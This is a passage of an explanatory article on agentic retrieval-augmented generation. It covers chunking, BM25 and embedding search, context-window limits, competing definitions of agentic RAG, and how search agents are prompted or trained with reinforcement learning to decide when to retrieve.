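# Agentic retrieval-augmented generation: how AI agents decide what to fetch and what to pass to one another

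## What are retrieval-augmented generation and multi-agent systems?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives relevant passages from an outside collection, such as an encyclopedia, a company's files or the web, before it answers a question. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, such as a search, and using the result to choose the next action. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or write to a common store to complete one task.

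### Why a model needs outside documents

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Training on a very large body of writing sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions and hold whatever factual knowledge it has. These numbers stop changing when training ends. In their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the result as frozen knowledge that may be incomplete, incorrect or out of date. For example, OpenAI's product page for GPT-6 Astra lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, so the model's parameters hold nothing about events after that date. A later cutoff would not help with a client's files or an internal product catalogue, because these never appear in public training text.

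One way to supply the missing material is to train the model further on it, which engineers call fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues list several obstacles. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, which many providers don't release. Its cost grows with the amount of material, and it can damage abilities the model already had. A model that lacks a fact also tends to invent a plausible one (a hallucination), and even when its answer is right, it cannot cite the passage that supports it.

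Supplying the missing text along with the question avoids most of this. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing instructions that Anthropic places before conversations with one of its models, provides a small example. It includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. Those events came after the model's training data ends, and according to the instructions, "Claude knows about them only from this notice". RAG automates the choice of what text to supply, which an employee presumably made by hand in this case.

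The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook. They combined a model's parameters, which they called parametric memory, with a searchable index of Wikipedia, which they called non-parametric memory. Google's REALM took a similar approach around the same time, according to *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025). On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues' best version matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a far larger model that answered from its parameters alone. They also showed that replacing the index updates what the system can answer, with no retraining.

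### From documents to an answer

In basic RAG, a program splits the collection into passages, or chunks, before anyone asks a question, because a whole book or long article is too coarse a unit to search. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Splitting at a fixed length is fast, but it can separate a sentence from the one that explains it. For example, "She finished the building in 1974" is of little use if the woman's name is in the previous chunk. Overlapping neighbouring chunks or splitting at the ends of sections reduces this problem.

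The program then builds an index, which makes the chunks searchable. The two common kinds of index correspond to two ways of turning a question into a search.

Keyword search looks for chunks that share words with the question. Rare words should count for more than common ones, and the usual measure of rarity is inverse document frequency. For a word *t* in a collection of *N* chunks, of which *n* contain the word, it is

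$$\mathrm{IDF}(t) = \log \frac{N}{n}$$

In a collection of 21 million chunks, a word that occurs in half of them gets a weight of about 0.7 (with natural logarithms), and a name that occurs in only 21 gets about 13.8. The standard scoring formula, BM25, adds up these weights over the words *t* of the question *q*. In the form that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give it, the score of a chunk *d* is

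$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

where *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |*d*| is the chunk's length and *L* the average length. The constant *b* controls the correction for long chunks. The constant *k*₁ limits the reward for repetition: if *k*₁ is 1.2 and the chunk has average length, ten occurrences of a word count for only about twice as much as one.

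Embedding search compares meanings instead. A neural network converts every chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that serves as a position in space, and its training places texts with related meanings close together. When a question arrives, a network converts it in the same way, and the program looks for the chunks whose positions lie nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

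$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

Search by meaning can match "Who designed the gallery?" to a passage about "the museum's architect", which keyword search would miss because the two share no important word. But Tang and colleagues consider keyword search safer for proper names, identifiers and code fragments, where the exact string matters. The two methods fail in different cases, so many systems use hybrid search, which runs both and merges the rankings.

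Either way, the system ranks the passages and keeps the top *k*. Often it ranks them twice. In a pipeline sketched by van Duijn and colleagues, a fast search collects 200 candidates, a slower and more accurate model reorders them, and the system keeps the best eight. The right *k* depends on the collection and the question. Raising it makes the system less likely to miss the passage that matters, but also lets in more irrelevant ones.

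Finally, the program puts the chosen passages and the question into one text and the model generates an answer from it, ideally with a citation for each claim and a refusal where the evidence falls short. Lewis and colleagues did this step differently. Their generator read each passage *z* separately with the question *x*, and the system then combined the resulting probabilities for an answer *y*, weighted by how relevant the retriever rated each passage:

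$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

Joining everything into one text has since become the default, because it works with any model that accepts a long enough input. In either arrangement, the model can give an answer that isn't in the passages. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, which means that it drew on knowledge stored in its parameters. Relying on its parameters can also lead a model to a wrong answer.

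### Context and its limits

The context is all the text a model receives for one call: instructions, retrieved passages, earlier conversation and, in a multi-agent system, messages from other agents. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function that turns a prompt into an answer and keeps nothing afterwards. A chatbot appears to remember what its user wrote earlier only because the surrounding software resends the conversation with every new message. The model therefore cannot use a fact that is in neither its parameters nor the current context.

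The context window is the maximum size of the context, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-6 Astra's window is 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* product page lists one million. The version of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues used, at up to 2.1 billion words, would fill such a window about two thousand times. Cost is a second constraint. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and doubles that rate for the whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens, so a single uncached prompt of a million tokens costs $20, excluding output.

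Retrieval can still be useful when a whole collection fits in a model's context window, because accuracy tends to fall as the context grows. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Overall scores were on average 24.3% lower when the range extended to a million tokens than when it stopped at 128,000. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for one version of GLM-4.7. Scores fell most for finding evidence and answering questions from it, the skills RAG relies on. The average somewhat overstates the effect, because the researchers cut the middle out of any text that exceeded a model's window, which could remove the evidence the model needed.

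Models can also lose accuracy on inputs far shorter than the maximum they accept. In tests for *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 became less accurate as the input grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and both did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the text. Models can also fabricate more answers when given longer documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and reports a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Most of the models also fabricated more answers about things the documents never mention. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from about 42% to 54%.

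Models are improving at some of this. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, found that leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, come close to perfect at locating a stated fact in 512,000 tokens. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' result, but the models were newer and the tests differed (one of Huang and colleagues' retrieval tests uses eight hidden items). The leading models still had trouble keeping track of changes. When a text described a long series of cup swaps and asked where the balls ended up, they often did no better than a naive guess. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve such puzzles by writing code, a restriction that a working agent would rarely face. Still, an agent's context is largely a record of changes, so this weakness matters more for agents than for a system that answers one question from eight passages.

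### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in a program that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness adds a list of tools to the context, with a description of each and the inputs it requires. Tools are programs that the model can request, typically a web search, a search over private files or a program that runs code. The model makes a tool call by writing a request in an agreed format, such as the name of the search tool followed by a query. The harness then runs the search, adds the result (called the observation) to the context and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps.

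If a search service is down or the model has written a malformed query, the error message becomes the next observation, and the model can correct the query or try another tool. Each round makes the context longer, and Van Duijn and colleagues warn that over many steps the original goal or a crucial early finding can get lost. A harness may therefore summarize old results, keep a short running note of the plan, or bring back only the parts of the history relevant to the current step.

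With a search engine among the tools, RAG can become agentic: the model decides at run time whether, what and how often to retrieve.

### A question that needs two searches

In an invented example, a user asks, "In what year was the architect of museum M's building born?" The collection has a page about the museum that names the architect, and a separate biography that gives the architect's year of birth but never mentions the museum.

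A basic RAG system searches once, with the words of the question. The question does not contain the architect's name, which is the one word that would find the biography. Keyword search gives the most weight to the rarest term, the museum's name, so it returns the museum's page. The biography does not contain the museum's name, and though it contains "architect" and "born", so do thousands of other biographies. Embedding search has the same problem, because the question lies close to texts about museum M and perhaps to texts about architects in general, but not to this architect in particular. A larger *k* would bring up the biography only by luck.

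Researchers call this a multi-hop question because the second search depends on the answer to the first. The system has to find out who designed the building, then search for that person's year of birth. Van Duijn and colleagues sketch a method that writes out all the sub-questions before the first search, with "When was Einstein born?" and "What is the Nobel Prize?" as examples. Those two questions are independent, but for museum M, nobody can write a usable second query until the first search has returned a name. One search might still succeed if the museum's page included the architect's dates, or if the model's parameters already held the name, but the system's designer can't rely on either.

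A single agent can handle this in two turns of its loop, or three agents could share the work. The first receives the question, searches for the museum and reports the architect's name. The second receives the name, searches for the biography and reports the year. The third receives both findings and writes the answer. All three may run on the same model, but the system is still multi-agent because each agent has its own context and findings pass between them as messages. The second agent never has to read about the museum, which keeps its context short. Tang and colleagues describe real systems with a similar division, such as MA-RAG, which separates planning, defining each step, extracting evidence and writing the answer. They also note that dividing the work adds communication and duplicates evidence.

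A question this small doesn't need three agents, but the example makes it easy to see each handoff, the passing of a finding from one agent to the next. The third agent has only the name and the year to work from. If the first agent picks the wrong architect, the second can return an accurate birth year for the wrong person.

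## When does retrieval become agentic?

The museum question needs two searches, but not necessarily an agent. A programmer who expected many questions of this form could write a fixed procedure: search with the user's words, have the model pick out the architect's name, search again with that name and the word "born", and have the model answer. The second query depends on the first result, but the model never chooses whether to search or what to do next. The main definitions of agentic RAG exclude this procedure, but they disagree about systems that leave the model only some of these choices.

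### Who decides the control flow

Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, including any branches and loops. Tang and colleagues call RAG agentic when the model decides the control flow while the system is running. If the designer decides it in advance, the system is a pipeline, even if it contains loops. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same criterion, control over when, what and how to retrieve.

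Tang and colleagues sort orchestration, the sequencing of the steps, into five kinds, in order of increasing freedom:

- Linear: each step runs once in a fixed order, as in basic RAG.
- Branching: the system follows several paths in parallel and merges the results. One system, RePlug, gives the model each retrieved document in a separate call and combines the output probabilities.
- Iterative: retrieval and generation alternate over several rounds, so text from one round can supply the query for the next.
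- Recursive: the system splits a question into parts and applies the same procedure to each part. Tree of Clarifications, for example, splits an ambiguous question into its possible readings until it can answer each one.
- Agentic: the model itself chooses the steps.

In the first four kinds, the designer fixes the control flow. The programmer's procedure for museum questions is iterative, with exactly two rounds. Most loops don't fix the number of rounds, so they need a rule for when to run another. Tang and colleagues point out that such a rule, unlike a fixed sequence, can fail by stopping before a round that the question needed. The rule determines only whether to continue, while in an agentic system the model also decides what the next step is.

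### Agentic RAG as a decision process

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", give a more formal definition. They describe agentic RAG as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully see. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Their version has seven parts:

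$$\langle \mathcal{S}_{env},\ \mathcal{A},\ \Omega,\ \mathcal{O},\ \pi_\theta,\ \mathcal{M},\ \mathcal{T} \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}_{env}$ is the set of possible states. The state at step $t$, written $s_t$, is the true content of the knowledge that the agent needs, which lies somewhere in the collection.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions: retrieve, reason, use another tool, or stop.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, such as passages that a search returns.
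- $\mathcal{O}(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of observation $o_t$, given the state and the action $a_t$.
- $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{M}_t)$ is the policy, the probability that the agent picks action $a_t$ given its memory. The subscript $\theta$ indicates that a language model implements the policy.
- $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the working memory: the question and everything the agent has found or concluded by step $t$.
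- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that an action moves the world from one state to the next.

For the museum question, $\mathcal{M}_0$ contains only the question. The policy picks a search for the museum, and the program adds the resulting page to the memory, so $\mathcal{M}_1 = \mathcal{M}_0 \cup \{o_0\}$. Next the policy picks a reasoning step, which adds a conclusion about who the architect was. It then picks a search for that person, and finally the stop action. The generator $G$ writes the answer $y = G(\mathcal{M}_T)$ from the memory at the last step, $T$. If the policy never stops, a limit $T_{max}$ ends the run. Mishra and colleagues add a reward separately from the seven parts, as an objective equal to the quality of the answer minus a penalty for the steps.

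They use this model to derive four properties that an agentic RAG system must have. Iterative control means that the system can take several steps before its final answer, in a feedback loop governed by the policy. Dynamic retrieval means that it composes its queries at run time from its current memory. Tool mediation means that it calls the retriever as an explicit function, which is one of several actions it can take. State persistence means that its memory lasts from one step to the next.

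Mishra and colleagues present their four conditions as necessary and sufficient, but the conditions are only necessary, so meeting all four doesn't establish that a system is agentic. The formalism doesn't separate agents from pipelines by itself, because any fixed procedure fits it if the policy gives probability 1 to the next scripted step. Mishra and colleagues call the policy "stochastic", but a language model can run an agent even if it always chooses its most probable output, which makes it as deterministic as a script. The $\theta$ excludes pipelines by requiring a language model to implement the policy, which is Tang and colleagues' test in different notation.

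### Two meanings of "state"

Another difficulty with the formalism is that Mishra and colleagues define the state in two different ways. They first define it as the hidden knowledge in the collection, but shortly afterwards write that $s_t$ represents "the evolving task context", including the question, the reasoning so far and the retrieved documents. The two definitions make different parts of the model redundant.

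If the state is the knowledge in the collection, it is hidden but it doesn't change, because searching an encyclopedia does not alter it. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ then has nothing to do. What changes is the agent's belief $b_t(s)$, the probability it assigns to each possible state $s$, which Bayes' rule updates after every observation:

$$b_{t+1}(s) \propto \mathcal{O}(o_t \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

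Before the first search, the belief is spread over many possible architects, and the museum's page concentrates it on one. No real system carries out this calculation over a large collection. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the memory $\mathcal{M}_t$ as a workable substitute for the belief.

If the state is the task context, the agent can see all of it, so the process is an ordinary Markov decision process rather than a partially observable one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agentic retrieval this way. In this formulation, the transition function $\mathcal{T}$ describes how each search changes the context, and the observation function $\mathcal{O}$ is redundant.

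Defining the state as a pair, made up of the collection's hidden, fixed contents and the visible, changing context, would resolve the ambiguity. The four properties hold either way, because they concern the policy, the actions and the memory. The ambiguity would matter to anyone who tried to calculate something from the model, such as the best moment to stop, which depends on what the collection might still contain. If the state is only the context, that information would have to enter through the probabilities of what the next search returns.

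### Four borderline systems

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, introduced IRCoT, which alternates between reasoning and searching. The program first searches with the question. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, which the program uses as the next query, and these two steps repeat until the model writes "answer is" or eight steps have passed. One of their example questions is in what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The roller coaster's Wikipedia page does not give the country, but once the model has written a sentence naming the maker, Mack Rides, the next search can find the country. With GPT-3 on four sets of multi-step questions, IRCoT found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the necessary paragraphs than a single search.

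The model influences the search, because its sentence becomes the query and its words can end the loop. But it cannot skip a search or choose a different action, and if it writes several sentences at once, the program keeps only the first. Tang and colleagues therefore class IRCoT as iterative. IRCoT also seems to fail Mishra and colleagues' tool mediation requirement, since the program searches on a schedule and the model never calls a tool. They still list IRCoT in their taxonomy of agentic RAG.

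*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) adds a decision before such a loop. It trains a small language model to sort questions into three classes: those the main model can answer unaided, those that need one search, and those that need several, which go to IRCoT. The classifier agreed with the researchers' automatically generated labels only 54.5% of the time, and it recognized fewer than a third of the questions that needed no search. Even so, with one of the main models tested, the system averaged 2.2 retrieval steps, against 4.7 for running IRCoT on every question, and lost about two points of F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. With a perfect classifier, it would have scored more than seven points higher than IRCoT and averaged 1.3 steps.

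In Adaptive-RAG, a language model decides at run time whether to retrieve and roughly how much. This model is separate from the one that answers, and it decides only once, before any evidence is retrieved. If the first search shows that a question is harder than it looked, the system cannot revise that decision. Tang and colleagues treat this as routing, a step that comes before retrieval. Adaptive-RAG fits more easily under the looser definition in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025), which includes among the marks of agentic RAG that agents manage retrieval strategies "based on query complexity". That is close to a description of Jeong and colleagues' classifier.

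FLARE, from Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, searches when the model seems unsure. The model drafts the next sentence $\hat{s}_t$ without looking anything up. The program then checks the probability $p(w)$ that the model gave to each token $w$ of the draft, and searches if any of them falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_{w \in \hat{s}_t} p(w) < \tau$$

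At a threshold of 0 the system never searches, and at 1 it searches for every sentence. When it searches, it bases the query on the draft, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. A wrong draft can mislead the search. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a draft says Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania instead of the University of Delaware. The system therefore either removes the doubtful words from the query or has a model turn them into a question, such as which university Biden attended.

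Mishra and colleagues use FLARE to distinguish active retrieval from agentic retrieval. They say an active system decides when to retrieve during a single pass of writing, often by a probability threshold, and only adds to its context. An agentic system plans explicitly, calls tools, and can discard poor results and try another query. Parts of this contrast don't fit FLARE well, because it drops the earlier documents at each new search and rewrites the doubtful sentence, though not sentences it has already accepted. The memory rule in Mishra and colleagues' own formalism also only adds. The threshold is a better reason to exclude FLARE, because the model produces the probabilities but the designer decided what should follow from them.

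Jiang and colleagues also tested a second version, in which the model writes search requests in the middle of its answer. The program pauses, runs the search and lets the model continue. This version passes Tang and colleagues' test because the model decides whether to search, what for and how often. However, Tang and colleagues discuss only the threshold version and class FLARE as iterative. Jiang and colleagues preferred the threshold version because they found the queries in the second version could be unreliable. They used GPT-3.5, which long predates today's tool-calling agents.

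The last of the four, *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), adds four kinds of special marker, called reflection tokens, to a model's vocabulary and trains the model to write them. One indicates whether a search would help with the next sentence. The others rate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports what the model has written, and how useful the response is. If the model indicates that a search would help, the program retrieves passages using the question and the preceding text. The model then drafts a continuation from each passage, and the program ranks the drafts by their ratings. The model doesn't write the query or choose the order of these steps.

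Tang and colleagues count Self-RAG as an early step toward agentic retrieval because it gives the model part of the control. But an operator can override the marker. In most of their tests, Asai and colleagues searched whenever the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.2, so the system could search even when the model gave "no" a higher probability. For a test that required citations, they set the threshold to 0, so the system in effect always searched. With these settings Self-RAG resembles FLARE, since both compare a probability with a number that a person chose. The remaining difference is that Asai and colleagues trained the marker to signal a need for retrieval, whereas FLARE infers the need from low probabilities for ordinary words.

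Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A-RAG*, offer a third definition with three principles. The model must choose its own strategy, the number of rounds must adapt to intermediate results, and each tool call must depend on what earlier calls returned. The definitions treat the four systems as follows:

| System | Tang and colleagues | Mishra and colleagues | Du and colleagues: strategy / rounds / tool calls |
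|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | Iterative | Appears to fail tool mediation, but is in the taxonomy | No / yes / borderline |
| Adaptive-RAG | Routing before retrieval | Classifier has no loop of its own | No / borderline / borderline |
| FLARE | Iterative | Active, not agentic | No / borderline / borderline |
| Self-RAG | Early step toward agentic | Search is not a free choice of action and query, but is in the taxonomy | No / yes / yes |

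Du and colleagues scored 18 methods, and only their own, A-RAG, met all three principles. A-RAG gives the model three search and reading tools and lets it choose among them. The designers still kept some control by having the program cap the number of steps, allow only one tool call at a time and block repeat views of the same chunk.

### Models that could search but don't

A model may have a search tool and not use it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models multiple-choice questions, half on widely known facts and half on news that probably came after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and about 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. It was right 38 of the 39 times it searched, and on most of the other news questions it answered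 that it lacked the information. The comparison isn't quite fair to Mistral Small, because it was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts, and GPT-5 mini didn't receive that instruction because of a software error.

GPT-5 mini answered almost all of the well-known questions without searching. The system is still agentic under Tang and colleagues' test, because the model itself chose not to search. Mishra and colleagues' iterative control also requires only that the loop *allow* several steps. Both definitions depend on what the model is free to do, so an agentic system can complete a run without retrieving anything.

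A model that searches on nearly every question is harder to classify. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with rewards only for correct answers. By the fiftieth training step, it searched on nearly every question, including ones it could have answered unaided. Training had made its decision to search almost as predictable as a rule would, though no rule in the program forced it to search and it still chose its own queries.

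### Rounds, parts and degrees

The number of retrieval rounds doesn't determine whether a system is agentic. IRCoT can run for eight rounds without the model ever choosing to search, while an agent can find its answer in the first round and decide to stop. Mishra and colleagues make this less clear by including a class of agentic RAG in which no later retrieval depends on what the system has found, which is hard to reconcile with their own requirement that retrieval be dynamic.

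The number of components doesn't determine whether a system is agentic either. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) compares two versions of a system built from the same modules. One runs them in a predetermined sequence, and the other gives them to an agent as tools and lets it decide which to use. A further version gives the agent a single search tool. By Tang and colleagues' test, this single-tool version is agentic, while the predetermined sequence is not, despite having several modules. By the same reasoning, a system with several agents is not agentic if a designer has scripted what each one does and when.

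Many working systems fall in between. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also describes agentic RAG as a state machine, a set of steps such as retrieving, grading, rewriting the query and generating, with conditions for moving between them. The designer chooses the steps and conditions, and the model's judgements determine the path through them. Tang and colleagues allow for such cases by treating agentic behaviour as a matter of degree. It depends, in their view, on how much the model controls, from a single retrieval decision to a whole search.

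Retrieval can be more or less agentic, but systems can't be ranked on a single scale. Self-RAG's model can decline to search, which IRCoT's model can't do. But IRCoT's model supplies the whole of each later query through its reasoning, while Self-RAG's query always includes the user's original question. Comparing two designs therefore requires asking separately who decides whether to search, what to search for, what to do with the results and when to stop.

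## How does an agent decide what to fetch and when to stop?

An agent working on the museum question makes each of these decisions several times. In this example, the architect is named Ana Keller (she and the museum are both invented), and the agent has one search tool, which returns three passages per query.

### One run through the museum question

The model first identifies what information is missing. It needs the architect's name, so it writes the query "museum M architect" and leaves out "born" and "year" for now.

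One of the three passages names Keller as the architect of the 1974 building. Another names a different architect for a wing added in 2009, and the third gives opening hours. The model concludes that the question refers to Keller and ignores the other two passages. In a simple agent loop, ignored passages stay in the context, so the other architect's name can still cause confusion later.

The next query, "Ana Keller born", returns a page about a swimmer of the same name. The page mentions no buildings, so the model rejects it and tries "Ana Keller architect biography". This finds a biography that gives 1931 as the year of birth but never mentions the museum, so there is a small chance that it describes another Ana Keller. The agent can answer now or run a fourth search to make sure.

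### When another search is worth its cost

The objective that Mishra and colleagues add to their model weighs the quality of the answer against the cost of the steps. In simplified notation, the best policy is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q - \lambda\,(c_0 + c_1 + \cdots + c_{T-1})\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs, $Q$ is the quality of the answer compared with an ideal one, and $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ in time, tokens or fees. The constant $\lambda$ converts that cost into units of answer quality. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, average quality is simply the chance of being right.

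Suppose that the designer would give up five percentage points of accuracy to avoid one search, so each search carries a penalty of 0.05 on this scale. If the agent has a 0.60 chance of being right and expects a search to raise it to 0.75, the gain of 0.15 exceeds the penalty, and the agent should search. If the chance is already 0.75 and a search would raise it only to 0.78, the gain of 0.03 is less than the penalty, and the agent should answer. The expected gain already accounts for the possibility that a search fails. For example, a search that is equally likely to raise the chance from 0.60 to 0.90 or leave it unchanged gives 0.75 on average.

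An agent that looks only one search ahead can stop too early on a multi-hop question. Suppose it starts with a 0.05 chance of guessing the year of birth. Finding the museum's page raises this only to 0.08, because it's hard to guess a birth year from a name alone. That gain of 0.03 is less than the 0.05 penalty for a search, so the search doesn't seem worthwhile by itself. But the name lets the agent find the biography, which raises the chance to 0.85. Together the two searches gain 0.80 for a penalty of 0.10, so the agent has to consider where a search could lead as well as what it returns.

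In practice, a language model writes either another query or an answer without calculating any of this, and its prompt and training determine which is more likely. The estimates implied by that choice can be wrong for several reasons. Tang and colleagues call models poor judges of what they know. In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to search only when they needed to, but a checking model still found errors in 32.6% of the steps that their most accurate agent completed without a search. The agent also can't tell in advance whether the collection contains the page it needs. And a page about the wrong Ana Keller may make the model more confident while making its answer worse.

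Mistakes of this kind are hard to learn from because, as Tang and colleagues point out, checking a decision means running the option the system did not choose. They describe a partial remedy, Rowen, which asks the model the same question in several forms, including paraphrases and other languages, and searches when the answers disagree. This takes extra model calls and misses errors that the model makes consistently.

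### Prompting a model to search

The simplest way to get this behaviour is to prompt the model for it. Yao and colleagues' ReAct, an early and influential method, prompts a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searches, and to adjust its reasoning after each result. The museum run above follows this pattern. Search-o1, from 2025, lets a model search on demand during a long chain of reasoning. Neither method requires changing the model's parameters.

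With small models, prompting can do worse than a single search. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested Search-o1 on seven sets of questions using Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. Search-o1 matched the reference answer 20.6% of the time, compared with 30.4% for basic RAG. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same word-overlap score, 36.4, for both approaches. Li and colleagues designed Search-o1 for large reasoning models, which Qwen2.5-7B is not, so these results are better evidence about small models than about Search-o1.

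Stronger models gain more from controlling their own retrieval. Du and colleagues gave models a single embedding-search tool and let them use it freely. On MuSiQue, a difficult set of multi-hop questions, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 38.6% with basic RAG to 43.8%, and the more capable GPT-5 mini's from 52.8% to 66.2%.

### Better search tools

Another way to improve an agent is to give it better tools. Du and colleagues' full system, A-RAG, has three. Its keyword tool scores a chunk $c$, with text $T_c$, for a list of keywords $\mathcal{K}$ as

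$$\mathrm{Score}(c, \mathcal{K}) = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} \mathrm{count}(k, T_c)\cdot |k|$$

where $|k|$ is the keyword's length in letters. Length is a crude substitute for the rarity that BM25 measures, but the tool needs no index prepared in advance. The semantic tool compares the query's embedding with that of every sentence and ranks each chunk by its best sentence. Both tools return only the matching sentences and the chunks' identifiers. A third tool opens a full chunk of about 1,000 tokens, or the chunks next to it.

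The agent can therefore see matching sentences before it decides which chunks to read in full. A keyword search for "Ana Keller" would show one sentence about swimming and another about buildings, and the agent would open only the chunk containing the sentence about buildings.

With GPT-5 mini, the three tools raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 66.2% to 74.1%, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop set, from 70.6% to 89.7%. Removing any one tool lowered accuracy by at most 4.7 points on MuSiQue and by less than one point on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so any two seem to provide most of the benefit. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained less from the extra tools. With that model, HippoRAG2, which follows links in a graph of entities by a fixed procedure, beat A-RAG on two of the five question sets.

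### Learning to search from the final answer

Jin and colleagues' Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to search, so nobody has to write example searches. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

The model's reasoning, its queries and the retrieved passages form one continuous text. The instructions tell the model to reason whenever it receives new information, allow it to search any number of times, and ask for an answer without a detailed explanation. The model writes each query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the program pauses the model, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts the top three passages and lets the model continue. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence saying that the action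 was wrong and needs rethinking.

The reward depends only on the final answer:

$$r(x, y) = \mathrm{EM}(a_{pred}, a_{gold})$$

EM, or exact match, is 1 if the predicted answer is the same as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. An attempt at the museum question that ends in "1931" earns 1 whether it took two searches or six. The full training objective also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but it doesn't subtract anything for searches, so $\lambda$ in Mishra and colleagues' terms is zero.

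Much of the text in each attempt comes from retrieved passages, which the model didn't write. Jin and colleagues exclude these passages from the parameter updates, a step called masking, so that training changes how the model reasons and searches without teaching it to produce Wikipedia passages. Removing masking lowered average accuracy from 43.1% to 34.3%.

The seven-billion-parameter model's 43.1% compares with 30.4% for basic RAG and 27.6% for a model trained the same way but without a search engine. A three-billion-parameter version reached 32.5%, against 27.0% for basic RAG. On the hard questions in MuSiQue, the larger model's score rose from 5.8% to 19.6%, so it still got about four in five wrong.

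Some of the improvement could come from the format of the answers. Exact match rejects a right answer inside a longer sentence, and training with this reward teaches a model to answer briefly. But under a more lenient rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer, Wu and colleagues still report 60.3% for Search-R1 and 45.3% for standard RAG. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method for training a model to search without example reasoning steps.

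Search-R1's model searched more as training went on, as one would expect when training doesn't penalize searches. *TeaRAG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined Search-R1 and a similar system, R1-Searcher, on a test in which 44% of the questions needed only one search. Both systems usually took more than one step even on those questions.

### Which search deserves the credit?

A reward based on the final answer can't show which searches helped. If the agent finds the right year after five searches, three of them useless, training encourages all five. If it correctly identifies Keller but then reports the swimmer's year of birth, training discourages the good first search along with the mistake.

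A second problem arises in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that makes several attempts at each question and compares them. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the score

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts. If all of them fail, or all succeed, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Wang and colleagues found that this happened in a substantial share of cases, especially with smaller models.

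Their method, Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO), also rewards each search for making the right answer more probable. After each turn $t$, the program appends the known right answer to the run so far and reads off the probability that the model gives to its tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_L$. The reward is the change since the previous turn:

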